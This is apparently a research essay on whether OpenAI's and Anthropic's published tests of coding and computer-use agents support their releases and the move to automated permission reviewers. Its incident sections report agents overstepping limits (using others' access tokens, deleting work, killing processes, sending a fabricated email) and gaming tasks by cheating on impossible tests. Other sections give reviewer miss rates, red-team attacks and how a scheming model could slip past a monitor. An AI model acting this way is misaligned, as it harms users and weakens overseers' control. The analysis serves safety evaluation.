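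This makes the agent easier to correct, but it also limits what a score can show. If a developer wrote a looser policy, a model that followed it would ask less often. The model would be deferring to the developer, but the person using the product might have expected it to ask. OpenAI published no results for policies that developers write.

OpenAI has also tried to discourage unnecessary questions, and its checks of ordinary ChatGPT conversations track "requesting unnecessary confirmations" as an unwanted behaviour. This makes sense in chat, where a needless question wastes time and nothing is at stake, but a model that learns to ask less there might also ask less when it operates a computer. The scores show no sign of this so far, since GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.2 Thinking did equally well on the new confirmation test.

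### Protecting the user's work

At first, OpenAI tested its coding agents for things other than deference. Its card for GPT-5-Codex, a coding model released in September 2025, covers harmful requests and prompt injection. OpenAI had also expanded its agents' network access. Codex cloud, which runs on OpenAI's servers, launched without it, and OpenAI later let users choose which sites the agent could visit for each project.

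OpenAI has said that the cautious launch reduced risks while it gathered feedback, and that users told it they understood the dangers and wanted the choice. Those users' agents had no network access, so their feedback gives little information about what the agent would do once connected.

The first test of destructive actions appeared in November 2025, in OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025). OpenAI explained that simple instructions such as "clean the folder" can lead an agent to run commands that erase data. Its coding models were more likely to attempt this when they came across edits the user had made during the run. In training, OpenAI had a simulated user make conflicting edits while the model worked, and rewarded the model for leaving them alone. The test measured how well the model preserved users' changes and avoided destructive actions.

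Scores rose from 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex to 0.75 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, where 1 is perfect. A month later, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) reported 0.76 for GPT-5.2-Codex on the same test. OpenAI did not publish the number of tasks, their length or the agent's permissions. The test also resembles the training, so the rise is good evidence that the training taught the models to leave a user's edits alone, but weaker evidence about other behaviours, such as whether they would use a password without authorization.

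The default sandbox doesn't help much with this type of failure, because it lets the agent edit the current project, where the user's unfinished edits are. Version control, which stores past versions of a project, protects only work that the user has already saved to it, so the agent's own restraint is often the main protection for unfinished work.

The score jumped to 0.88 with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the same training as before, plus new instructions in the command-line version of Codex telling the model to clarify conflicting edits with the user before continuing. OpenAI did not separate the effect of the instructions from that of the training. If the test included the instructions, part of the gain may depend on a user being there to reply. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, welcomed the improvement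 but pointed out that a 12% failure rate remained.

In March 2026 OpenAI added a second test using "challenging, long-rollout traces", meaning records of long runs. At the end of a run, the agent had to undo its own changes in a workspace that also contained simulated work by the user. OpenAI scored whether the agent undid its changes perfectly and whether the user's work survived.

| Model | Destructive-action avoidance | Own changes perfectly undone after a long run | User's work preserved after a long run |
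|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | Not published | Not published |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | Not published | Not published |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |

GPT-5.3-Codex had the best score on the original test but the worst on the long-run test, where it preserved the user's work less than half as often as GPT-5.2-Codex. The long-run scores suggest it was the least safe choice for protecting work on this kind of task, though someone comparing the models in February 2026 would have concluded it was the safest.

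OpenAI chose difficult cases, so these results don't show how often the models fail in everyday use. Undoing many hours of changes is also harder than leaving someone's edits alone. But a model's ranking on the original test didn't predict its ranking on the long one. Users had only the original scores when they chose a model, because OpenAI published the long-run results four weeks after it released GPT-5.3-Codex and eleven weeks after GPT-5.2-Codex.

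OpenAI published both tests alongside a model that it had trained to do better on them. A company naturally finds a problem, builds a test to measure it and then trains against it, so users of the older models learned how weak those models were only when a replacement was ready. GPT-5.4 Thinking was a large improvement, but it still failed to preserve the user's work in nearly half of the long runs.

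### Anthropic's tests of overeager actions

Anthropic released computer use in October 2024 but first published measurements of overeager actions in that setting about 16 months later, in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Earlier cards had concentrated on reward hacking, in which a model cheats on a task, for example by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Anthropic developed the overeagerness tests after its staff noticed early versions of Opus 4.6 taking steps that nobody had approved.

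Some of these incidents involved access credentials. An employee asked the model to open a pull request on GitHub, a site for sharing code, but the model had no login. It found an access token it knew belonged to a different user and used that. In another case, the model needed to search the company's internal knowledge base but had no tool for it. It found a token for Slack, a workplace messaging service, and used it to post a question in a public channel from its user's account. Anthropic notes that it had deliberately given the model broad permissions on that machine, so a permission system would not have stopped it.

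Other incidents involved carelessness. The model once stopped all of a user's processes because it thought one of them was broken, and once destroyed a user's existing code changes. It also used an internal feature for a purpose the feature clearly wasn't meant for, which required turning on a setting whose name warned that people who misused it would be fired.

To look for incidents that nobody had reported, Anthropic had an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, check about 10% of the new model's actions in Claude Code during internal use. This turned up occasional incidents of the same kinds and nothing worse. The check has an advantage over constructed tests because it covers real work, with whatever permissions and run lengths the staff chose. But Anthropic didn't publish an incident rate or break down the results by permission mode or session length, so outsiders can't use the check to judge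 whether the model behaved worse when people supervised it less.

Anthropic's new coding test had more than a hundred realistic scenarios, such as routine file edits where the obvious approach would corrupt data. Opus 4.5 graded each run from 1 to 10 on several qualities, including whether the agent followed the user's intent and avoided destructive commands. Opus 4.6 scored modestly higher than Opus 4.5 on most of these. It was more likely to warn users that their instructions would cause data loss, and to push back on requests to skip safety checks. Extra instructions to check with the user when uncertain noticeably improved Opus 4.6's safety score.

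The results were less reassuring on impossible coding tasks, where the model could either give up or cheat. Opus 4.6 cheated on 50% of the tasks, and on 23% when its instructions asked it to report an unreasonable task instead of working around it. This was an improvement on Opus 4.5, which cheated on 55% and 35%, respectively.

In computer-use tests, Anthropic made the intended solution impossible and added a clearly unwanted shortcut, such as credentials that would get the agent past a login page. Opus 4.6 took these shortcuts slightly less often than Opus 4.5, but it more often worked around the obstacle in other ways without asking. When asked to forward an email that didn't exist, it sometimes wrote one from invented information and sent it. When asked to label an issue in a code repository that didn't exist, it created the repository and an issue to label.

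Anthropic ran these tests with instructions that encouraged or discouraged overeager behaviour. Unlike earlier models, Opus 4.6 was often overeager even when its instructions discouraged it. The tasks were always impossible, so the results probably exaggerate how often this happens in ordinary use. They are still good evidence about deference, because the right response to an impossible task is to stop and tell the user.

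The same model did better than its predecessor in the coding scenarios but worse in computer use. Testing only one product would have missed this difference. Separate misuse tests had similar results. The Decoder quotes Anthropic's conclusion that its standard alignment training is "likely less effective in GUI settings", meaning when the model operates a graphical interface.

A test can also easily leave out deference by accident. In another part of the card, Anthropic took conversations in which older models had behaved badly and had newer ones respond from the same point. If a newer model asked the user a question where the older model had gone ahead, Anthropic often couldn't score the response and excluded it. Anthropic warned that changes in how readily models use tools could bias the results for the same reason. The conversations came from its website and app, but a test of an agent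 could easily lose the same information, and a question may be what the user would have wanted.

Anthropic wrote that overeager behaviour in computer use needed more work. It also judged Opus 4.6 about as trustworthy overall as Opus 4.5 in internal use, and released it. The new tests continued after Opus 4.6, as a later Anthropic system card also has a section on overly agentic behaviour in computer use.

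### The length of the tests and the length of the runs

OpenAI's tests of its browser agents resembled the advertised use fairly well. OpenAI presented Operator as a way to run everyday errands under the user's oversight. It tested the agent on errands and checked whether the agent turned to the user at the right moments.

The tests matched the advertised use less closely for coding agents. OpenAI advertised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as able to work over "millions of tokens in a single task" (a token is a short piece of text). It described GPT-5.2-Codex as better at long projects, and GPT-5.3-Codex as able to take on long-running tasks. It did not report how long the destructive-action tasks lasted for any of the three models. It gave no length in hours or actions even for the long-run test in March.

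OpenAI also did not state which permissions Codex had in the destructive-action test. The Codex cards describe the default sandbox in detail, but users can turn on the network or approve a command to run outside the sandbox with full access. If the test used the defaults, its results would apply better to users who kept them than to users who had approved wider access.

Outside testing didn't fill this gap. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had an even chance of completing tasks that take a person 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. It also concluded that the model added little risk of automating AI research or copying itself beyond human control, but those risks have little to do with deference to a user. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post.

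Some of Anthropic's coding scenarios were very small jobs, such as correcting three known values in a settings file. By then, about one in a thousand Claude Code turns ran for more than 45 minutes. The sample of internal use must also have included some long sessions, but Anthropic did not report them separately.

### Verdicts on the releases

The table applies the four verdicts to each release. They do not reflect whether the results were good.

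| Release | Evidence on deference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Computer use for Claude, October 2024 | Anthropic's first measurements of overeager actions in computer use came 16 months later, on newer models. | Partly refreshed |
| Operator, January 2025 | OpenAI published the confirmation test and the error count at release, for supervised errands. | Refreshed |
| Operator with o3, May 2025 | OpenAI reran the confirmation test on the new model. | Refreshed |
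| Network access for Codex cloud, 2025 | OpenAI cited feedback from users whose agents had no network access. | Carried forward |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | OpenAI tested confirmations again, but did not separate the browser from the newer tools. | Partly refreshed |
| GPT-5-Codex, September 2025 | The destructive-action score came two months later. | Partly refreshed |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | The destructive-action score came at release, with no results for the long runs that OpenAI advertised. | Partly refreshed |
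| GPT-5.2-Codex, December 2025 | OpenAI reran the destructive-action test at release. Long-run results came eleven weeks later. | Partly refreshed |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | OpenAI reran the destructive-action test at release. Long-run results came four weeks later. | Partly refreshed |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Anthropic published new tests and monitored internal use, without results by run length or permission mode. | Partly refreshed |
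| GPT-5.4 Thinking, March 2026 | OpenAI published new confirmation and long-run tests, but no results for policies that developers write. | Partly refreshed |

Some of these verdicts are close calls. ChatGPT agent could count as refreshed, because its terminal could do so little that the missing results probably didn't matter much. The verdict on computer use is generous, because the later tests provide little evidence about the model Anthropic released in 2024.

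The two releases in the table that clearly came with updated evidence were also the most closely supervised. OpenAI assumed that a user would be present, designed Watch Mode to keep them there, and tested whether the agent checked with them. The number of tests grew as coding agents ran for longer, but none covered long runs until March 2026.

### How many agents have safety documentation?

OpenAI and Anthropic publish more than most developers do. The *2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer et al., 2026), the latest edition of a public survey of agents and their safety documentation, covers 30 of the most widely deployed agents. Seven researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from public documents, and at least one other researcher checked every entry.

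The AI Agent Index found that only 4 of the 30 agents had a system card of their own. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and 23 agents had no third-party testing. The Index found no public information for 227 of its 1,350 fields, with the gaps concentrated in safety and in how agents interact with other systems. Capability results were somewhat easier to find, with benchmark scores available for 9 agents.

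The Index does not count tests of deference separately. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes an agent-specific system card as covering the agent's autonomy, its behaviour and an analysis of real-world risks. A developer could publish one without testing whether the agent asks before it acts. Only five agents came with any internal safety results, so at most five could have included tests of deference.

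Some of the other 25 agents may have private test results, but outsiders can't check them. This matters most to organisations deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised. Published results would let someone choosing among the 30 agents compare the safety of only a few.

### The defence that a system card covers a model

Many agents run on another company's model, and their makers could point to that model's system card instead of writing their own. OpenAI and Anthropic could similarly argue about their own products that a system card describes a model, while the user or their employer chooses the permissions. OpenAI's coding cards fit this view, as they present the strict defaults as a baseline that users can expand. OpenAI's account of how it runs Codex internally also presents the sandbox, approval rules and network limits as decisions for the organisation that deploys the agent.

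This argument has some merit. An agent product has too many settings for a developer to test every combination, but the developer can instead test the model under the loosest conditions, with no safeguards and nobody watching. If the model behaves well there, stricter settings should only make it safer. OpenAI did something like this with Operator when it counted the errors of a version without safeguards.

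However, this only works if the developer tests the loosest conditions, and the coding cards give little sign of that. OpenAI did not state which permissions it used for the destructive-action test, and Anthropic did not break down its internal use by permission mode. A good result under unknown conditions could come from strict permissions, which would make it much weaker evidence about users with looser ones.

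A model's behaviour also depends on the product around it, as Qu and colleagues found when they ran the same model in Claude Code and OpenHands. In Anthropic's coding test, the model scored higher on safety when its instructions told it to check with the user. OpenAI moved its confirmation policy into the model's instructions, so how often GPT-5.4 Thinking asks for confirmation depends partly on what a developer writes there. Testing a model on its own therefore can't give a rate of asking or overstepping that holds in every product.

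Developers also cite strict settings in their system cards as evidence of safety. OpenAI listed Watch Mode, the limited terminal and the disabled memory among the reasons ChatGPT agent was safe to release. If system cards include such settings when they reduce risk, they should also disclose when those settings are loosened.

Testing the main settings seems feasible. Anthropic ran its computer use test under several sets of instructions, and could presumably do the same for the permission modes in Claude Code. Users can't expect a developer to have tested every unusual allow rule they write, but a developer has much less excuse for not testing a mode that it designs, names and encourages people to use. If it prefers to keep such tests out of the model's system card, it could publish them when it announces the mode.

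## What evidence supported replacing human approval with an automated reviewer?

Anthropic and OpenAI both published tests of their automated reviewers. Anthropic published its first results in March 2026, the month it released auto mode, and more in August, a week before it made auto mode the default. OpenAI published results a week after it released Auto-review in April. Most of these tests measure how often the reviewer stops a dangerous action, and very few measure how often the agent attempts one.

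### How the reviewers decide

Most actions never reach a reviewer. Claude Code exempts reads and edits inside the project, and Anthropic justifies exempting edits on the grounds that users can check them later through version control. Codex reviews only requests to leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a snapshot of use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and asked the user after the other three.

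The two products therefore leave different actions to the model's judgement. In Claude Code, a shell command that deletes unfinished work inside the project goes to the reviewer, but Codex can usually run the same command without review because the command stays inside the sandbox. So OpenAI's long-run tests, in which its models often failed to preserve the user's work, matter more for Codex users.

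Anthropic's reviewer works in two stages. A fast check gives a one-word verdict on each action and leans towards blocking it. If it flags the action, the same model reasons step by step about whether the flag was a mistake. It checks the action against more than twenty blocking rules, covering risks such as irreversible deletion, sending data outside the company and skipping checks on shared systems. It then checks whether any of a few standard exceptions apply and whether the user authorised the action.

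OpenAI's reviewer is itself a Codex agent, and ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking at launch. It weighs the user's intent, the security policy and the likely damage. It can look up missing facts with read-only commands, though OpenAI says it rarely does. Anthropic's reviewer doesn't see the results of commands, so it can't tell whether the agent found a job number in a search or made it up. But on Anthropic's test of overeager actions, the reviewer did worse when it could also see the agent's explanations and command results.

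When the reviewer refuses an action, both products tell the agent not to work around the block. Both also step in after three refusals in a row. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after 20 refusals in a session as well, and Codex also interrupts the agent after ten among the last 50 reviews in a turn. A Codex user can approve one retry of a denied action, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse. Claude Code's reviewer should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Anthropic says Claude Code denies an action if a server-side review fails to produce a verdict.

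A person therefore mostly gets involved when the agent chooses to ask or when the reviewer has repeatedly refused its requests. Users can write rules that require their approval for particular actions, but few people who keep the default settings will have any.

### What the companies published at launch

Anthropic tested the complete reviewer on three sets of actions, and also reported how the fast check would do by itself.

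| Test set | What Anthropic measured | Fast check alone | Full reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from staff use of Claude Code | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The step-by-step check removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff to interrupt the agent's work less often, which is understandable because a product that refused one harmless action in twelve would probably lead some people to go back to skipping checks altogether.

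Anthropic called the 17% miss rate "the honest number", and it is the most relevant figure in the launch evidence because the actions came from real work. But it rests on about nine misses among 52 actions. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%, using the Wilson method, which works better for small samples.

That range is also valid only if the 52 actions are a fair sample of overeager actions, which is doubtful. Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used the set to tune the fast check and to choose between designs, so the reviewer could easily do worse on new actions.

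In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. It might take a request to "clean up the PR" as permission to force-push, which overwrites the history of the work on the server. Agents overstep for much the same reason, by reading too much into a vague request. The reviewer and the agent are also both Claude models, so they may make the same mistakes more often than an agent and a person would.

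OpenAI tested its reviewer on synthetic dangerous cases because its internal traffic contained too few real ones. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, covering unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. They don't give the number of cases, so outsiders can't calculate a range like the one for Anthropic.

A 90.3% catch rate can't be fairly compared with Anthropic's 83%. Anthropic's reviewer missed far fewer of the synthetic data leaks than of the real overeager actions. This suggests that synthetic cases are easier, although the two sets also cover different dangers.

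OpenAI's reviewer denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that involved running an attacker's code, stealing secrets or uploading data. When other categories were included, such as destructive deletions, it denied 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the extra misses were not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed with the reviewer. They may be right, but deletion is one of the main ways that coding agents overstep, so a separate score for it would have been useful.

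The reviewer also approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that OpenAI compared with users' own approvals. Trębacz and colleagues present this as a measure of usability, which seems right because users approve nearly everything, so agreement with them is weak evidence of safety.

Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's testers sometimes misled the reviewer into approving commands, and warn that it does not protect against scheming, in which a model strategically hides what it is trying to do. Such a model could make a dangerous request look harmless, or act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check its actions. Anthropic makes a slightly stronger claim for its design, arguing that a reviewer that ignores the agent's explanations can still stop a deceptive model whose action breaks a rule. Neither company claims that its reviewer would catch a deceptive model whose actions look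 harmless.

### Independent tests of auto mode

The first independent test appeared less than two weeks after auto mode's release. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for server maintenance and similar work. In each, the user's goal was clear but the exact target, the possible extent of the damage or the level of risk was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode failed to block 81.0% of those it should have blocked.

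Part of the reason is that 36.8% of the actions were edits inside the project, which the reviewer never checks. Auto mode's miss rate was highest in clean-up tasks, at 92.9%. Agents in those tasks often edited files directly when the usual command-line tool was unavailable. That tool would be available more often in real work, so 92.9% is probably too high an estimate for ordinary use.

The reviewer also did badly on the 160 actions it did see, missing 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocking 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues say their results don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests. The miss rate in ordinary use depends on how often users make requests this ambiguous, which neither test measures. Anthropic has strengthened the reviewer since April, for example by showing it whether a project has unsaved changes before a command that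 could discard them.

Outsiders can read the code and policy of OpenAI's reviewer, but Anthropic hasn't released the source code of auto mode. *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of defences for agents, therefore had to test auto mode inside Claude Code, by instructing the agent to propose a particular action and recording the verdict. Sometimes the agent never proposed the action, so *Ajar* scored auto mode on fewer cases than the other defences. When the researchers put the same instruction in the user's message, auto mode allowed every action. This is consistent with auto mode treating the user's words as authorisation, but it also means that small differences in test setup can completely change the result.

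METR and Redwood Research, both safety nonprofits, found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has since fixed them.

### The case for the August default

In August 2026 Anthropic reported several months of work on whether auto mode was at least as safe as a typical user clicking through permission prompts. For the largest test, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

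Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode caught almost all the dangerous commands that attentive testers caught, and many that they missed. About one dangerous command in ten got past both. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that 11% of dangerous actions would still have gone ahead.

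The testers had little reason to be careful. They worked in an environment built for the study, so approving a bad command put none of their own files at risk, and because they were paid to finish a session, they may have wanted to get through it quickly. Real users with something to lose probably read commands more closely. But even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would catch about 41%, less than half of what auto mode caught.

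Fatigue seems to be part of the problem. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. This is good evidence that asking a person to approve every command provides weak protection in long sessions.

The study provides no evidence about deference, because the dangerous command came from the vendor, not the agent. It also tested the reviewer where it should be strongest. In March the reviewer mostly failed when it had to judge consent, which is much less of a question when a command is clearly dangerous. Anthropic did not report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the same sessions.

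Anthropic's second comparison used real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, from accounts that had opted in to sharing their data. A model graded each session on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

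These are rates among flagged sessions, so they depend on what gets flagged. Suppose ten sessions in each mode contained serious unintended harm, but the pipeline flagged 160 manual sessions and 400 auto mode sessions. The rates would then be 6.3% and 2.5%. The pipeline might flag auto mode sessions more readily if, for example, the commands that the reviewer blocked looked alarming. Anthropic didn't publish the number of flagged sessions or the total number of sessions in each mode, so outsiders can't rule this out.

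Users also chose their own mode at the time. Anthropic advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, so they may have done their riskiest work in Manual mode, which would raise Manual mode's rate even if auto mode prevented nothing. Auto mode's rate could also have been raised if more adventurous users preferred it. The comparison is suggestive, but it is much weaker evidence than a study that assigned the mode at random.

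The customer evidence is weaker still. Gusto, a payroll software company, reported that the reviewer had refused at least one action in about 10% of its sessions since mid-May, and Anthropic took this as evidence that the reviewer was useful. False alarms alone could produce that figure. At the 0.4% false-alarm rate that Anthropic reported in March, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one wrongful refusal. Claude Code takes around ten actions per prompt, so a session would reach 26 actions in about three prompts.

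### Attacks by outside testers

Anthropic also asked Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack auto mode. Apollo spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to strengthen the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, and Apollo tested it again on a set of attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen. On that set, the reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

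The 7% figure includes attacks that Anthropic had already worked on, but this doesn't seem to have lowered it much. If the reviewer had also missed 12% of the unseen set at first, the reported changes would have brought that down to about 8% (half of the 12% it missed, plus 2% of the 88% it caught).

Apollo Research's own account of the work, *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), includes no miss rates, so Anthropic is the only public source for these numbers. Apollo describes the campaign as a pilot to develop its methods. It also asks what counts as informed consent when a user's task runs for hours or days, which can't be determined from the miss rates. Apollo expects to repeat such campaigns when developers release new reviewers or when models become riskier.

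Anthropic cautions that the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the miss rate on real traffic may differ. It could be higher, because an agent that oversteps while trying to help can be harder to catch than an attacker. The 52 real overeager actions from March would be the natural way to check. Anthropic said then that it would keep expanding that set, but its August post gives no new figure for it.

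Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test resistance to prompt injection, using 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen and trying each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. In the same test, 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review.

This result provides very little evidence about Anthropic's reviewer, because the attacks hardly ever worked without it. Without the checks, attacks succeeded against the Claude models 0.09% of the time on average, which matches two successes in 2,160 attempts. Anthropic notes that the results are best read as a measurement of the underlying models.

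The test is more informative about OpenAI's safeguards. The attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review on, so the sandbox and the reviewer together cut the success rate by more than two-thirds. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, and that version could perform differently.

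None of the 720 attempts succeeded, but they consisted of ten attempts at each of 72 scenarios, and attempts at the same scenario are not independent. With no successes in 72 scenarios, as many as about 4% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable. Willison wanted more independent confirmation before he would believe that Anthropic had solved prompt injection for Claude Code users.

Trajectory Labs tested whether the models resisted hostile text with nobody approving their actions. This was a test of deference in one sense, because an agent that resists hostile text keeps to what its user asked for. But it didn't test for overeagerness, in which an agent exceeds its instructions while trying to follow them, even with no attacker involved. A model that ignores every hostile web page could still delete a colleague's branches.

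### From careful users to average ones

When Anthropic launched auto mode in March, it called manual approval "a safe default" and described auto mode as less risky than skipping all permissions. It conceded that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for people who approved each action carefully. By August, Anthropic was comparing auto mode with typical manual approval, asking whether it was "as safe or safer than an average user clicking through prompts". It concluded that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested.

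Both claims can be true, since the average user is not careful. The later comparison is also the right one for a default, which mostly affects people who have never chosen a setting. Users who had chosen to skip all checks could keep doing so, and the change would make them safer only if they accepted the offer to switch.

The tester study slightly weakens the earlier concession. Auto mode blocked the planted command in 137 of 143 cases. For clearly dangerous commands like this one, users careful enough to refuse them would lose little by switching.

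Careful users have a bigger advantage over the automated reviewer when a command is dangerous only in some circumstances. A person who asked the agent to clean up old branches knows whether they meant the ones on the server, while the reviewer has to infer it from a few words. The tester study could not measure that advantage because the vendor chose a command that anyone should refuse.

The comparison with the average user also leaves out how many actions the agent takes in each mode. Permission prompts slow the agent down, so a session in Manual mode tends to include fewer actions. Auto mode lets the agent run for longer and nudges it to ask fewer clarifying questions. A reviewer that catches a larger share of dangerous actions could still let more of them through in total if the agent attempts enough extra ones, which depends partly on how long it runs.

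Anthropic still recommended in August that users review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves, and its documentation says auto mode "does not guarantee safety". Users can follow this advice only if they know about it and switch modes. After August, a new user could begin high-stakes work in auto mode without choosing it.

### Automated review in other Claude apps

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced automated review as the default in most Claude apps. It wrote that it had used its findings to strengthen auto mode across all its products, but its published data covered only Claude Code.

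Anthropic had already turned its main app into an agent. In September, Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude* announced that the company was merging its chat app with Cowork, an agent for general work, and assured users, "You keep the final say." According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Merges Claude Chat and Cowork for Enterprise Users* (2026), when a business customer's task needs to run code or work with files, Claude moves it to an isolated sandbox on Anthropic's servers and returns the finished work for review.

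Some of the Claude Code evidence probably carries over. An agent in an isolated sandbox on a server can do less damage than one running on a programmer's laptop. People who don't write software are also less able to judge a command in a permission prompt, so asking them to approve each one may protect them even less than it protected the testers.

Other parts of the evidence apply less well outside coding. The testers were working on code, and Apollo attacked coding sessions. If the other apps also let edits skip review, the justification that users can check them through version control would be weaker, because folders of contracts or spreadsheets often have no version control. Office work also has different dangers, such as sending a customer the wrong quote, and the published tests include nothing similar. Anthropic may have good internal results on such cases, but users couldn't check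 them before the default changed.

On 21 October, a day before the announcement, Anthropic introduced an agent with a stricter design. CNA's *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app* describes Claude Duet as a proactive assistant that watches a user's connected apps, can make purchases, and requires the user's approval for sensitive actions. Inc. Russia reports that Duet uses the same reviewer as Claude Code, plus another that blocks the sharing of highly sensitive data. The user must still approve each message, payment, signature and deletion, and Duet can't trade securities or move money between accounts even with approval.

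Some extra caution is normal in a limited preview, but Duet's design shows that Anthropic did not think the reviewer could replace people for every kind of action outside coding. According to the announcement for the other apps, risky actions will be blocked while Claude looks for another route, but the announcement doesn't specify which actions still need a person's approval.

### Evidence about the safeguard and evidence about the model

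Almost all of the new evidence concerns the reviewer. Anthropic's examples of the reviewer's successes are less reassuring about the agent, because they show it overstepping. In one internal session, Claude tried to shut down processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of programs on a computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. In another, it was asked to set up read-only access to billing and tried to use a role with full administrative control. The reviewer stopped both attempts, but Anthropic didn't say how often the agent overstepped like this.

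The evidence doesn't include how often agents attempt such things. That rate matters because even a mediocre reviewer leaves little harm if agents rarely overstep, while a good one may not be enough if they overstep constantly. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trained to finish tasks is under pressure to treat an approval boundary as "just another obstacle to overcome". They monitor for attempts to game the reviewer, but report no rate. They do say that Codex finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of refusals, which is the closest either company comes to measuring how its agent responds to correction.

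By May, outside researchers had measured how often coding agents' runs were overeager with approval turned off. Qu and colleagues found rates from 5.4% to 27.7% in Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, depending on the product and the model. Switching the model within a single product changed the rate by as much as 15.9 percentage points, so an older model's result can't stand in for that of a newer one such as Opus 5, which Anthropic released after the test.

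When Anthropic analysed security exercises in which its models had attacked real organisations, it judged such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use and added that auto mode, among other safeguards, would provide a further layer of defence. A second layer is sensible, but tests of the automated reviewer can't support the claim that the model itself is unlikely to behave this way.

Each published miss rate describes one version of a reviewer under one set of rules, and both can change. Anthropic's reviewer ran on Sonnet 4.6 in March. Anthropic later made Sonnet 5 the default, with other models as a fallback when it is unavailable, and recent versions of Claude Code let users choose the reviewer's model. Companies can also rewrite the policy that OpenAI's reviewer follows.

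| Change | Evidence about the reviewer | Evidence about the model's deference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode preview, March 2026 | Anthropic published results on real and synthetic actions. | Anthropic had tested Opus 4.6 a month earlier, without a breakdown by permission mode. | Partly refreshed |
| Auto-review in Codex, April 2026 | OpenAI published results on synthetic actions a week after release. | OpenAI had earlier scores for destructive actions, under unstated permissions. | Partly refreshed |
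| Auto mode as the default in Claude Code, August 2026 | Anthropic published the tester study, the flagged sessions and the outside attacks a week before the change. | Trajectory Labs tested resistance to prompt injection without the reviewer. Anthropic reported no rate of overeager attempts. | Partly refreshed |
| Automated review as the default in most Claude apps, October 2026 | Anthropic referred to its data on Claude Code. | Anthropic published nothing new. | Carried forward |

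The August default comes closest to having refreshed evidence. Anthropic published its evidence in time, drew on several sources and compared auto mode with the manual approval it was replacing. But the reviewer doesn't check edits inside a project, and in Anthropic's own study it allowed about one in nine clearly dangerous commands. For those actions, the user still depends on the model. If the reviewer checked every action and rarely failed, the evidence could be enough for someone who cares only about whether users suffer more harm, since a good reviewer protects people whether or not the model defers.

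## When does evidence from short, supervised runs hold for long, unattended ones?

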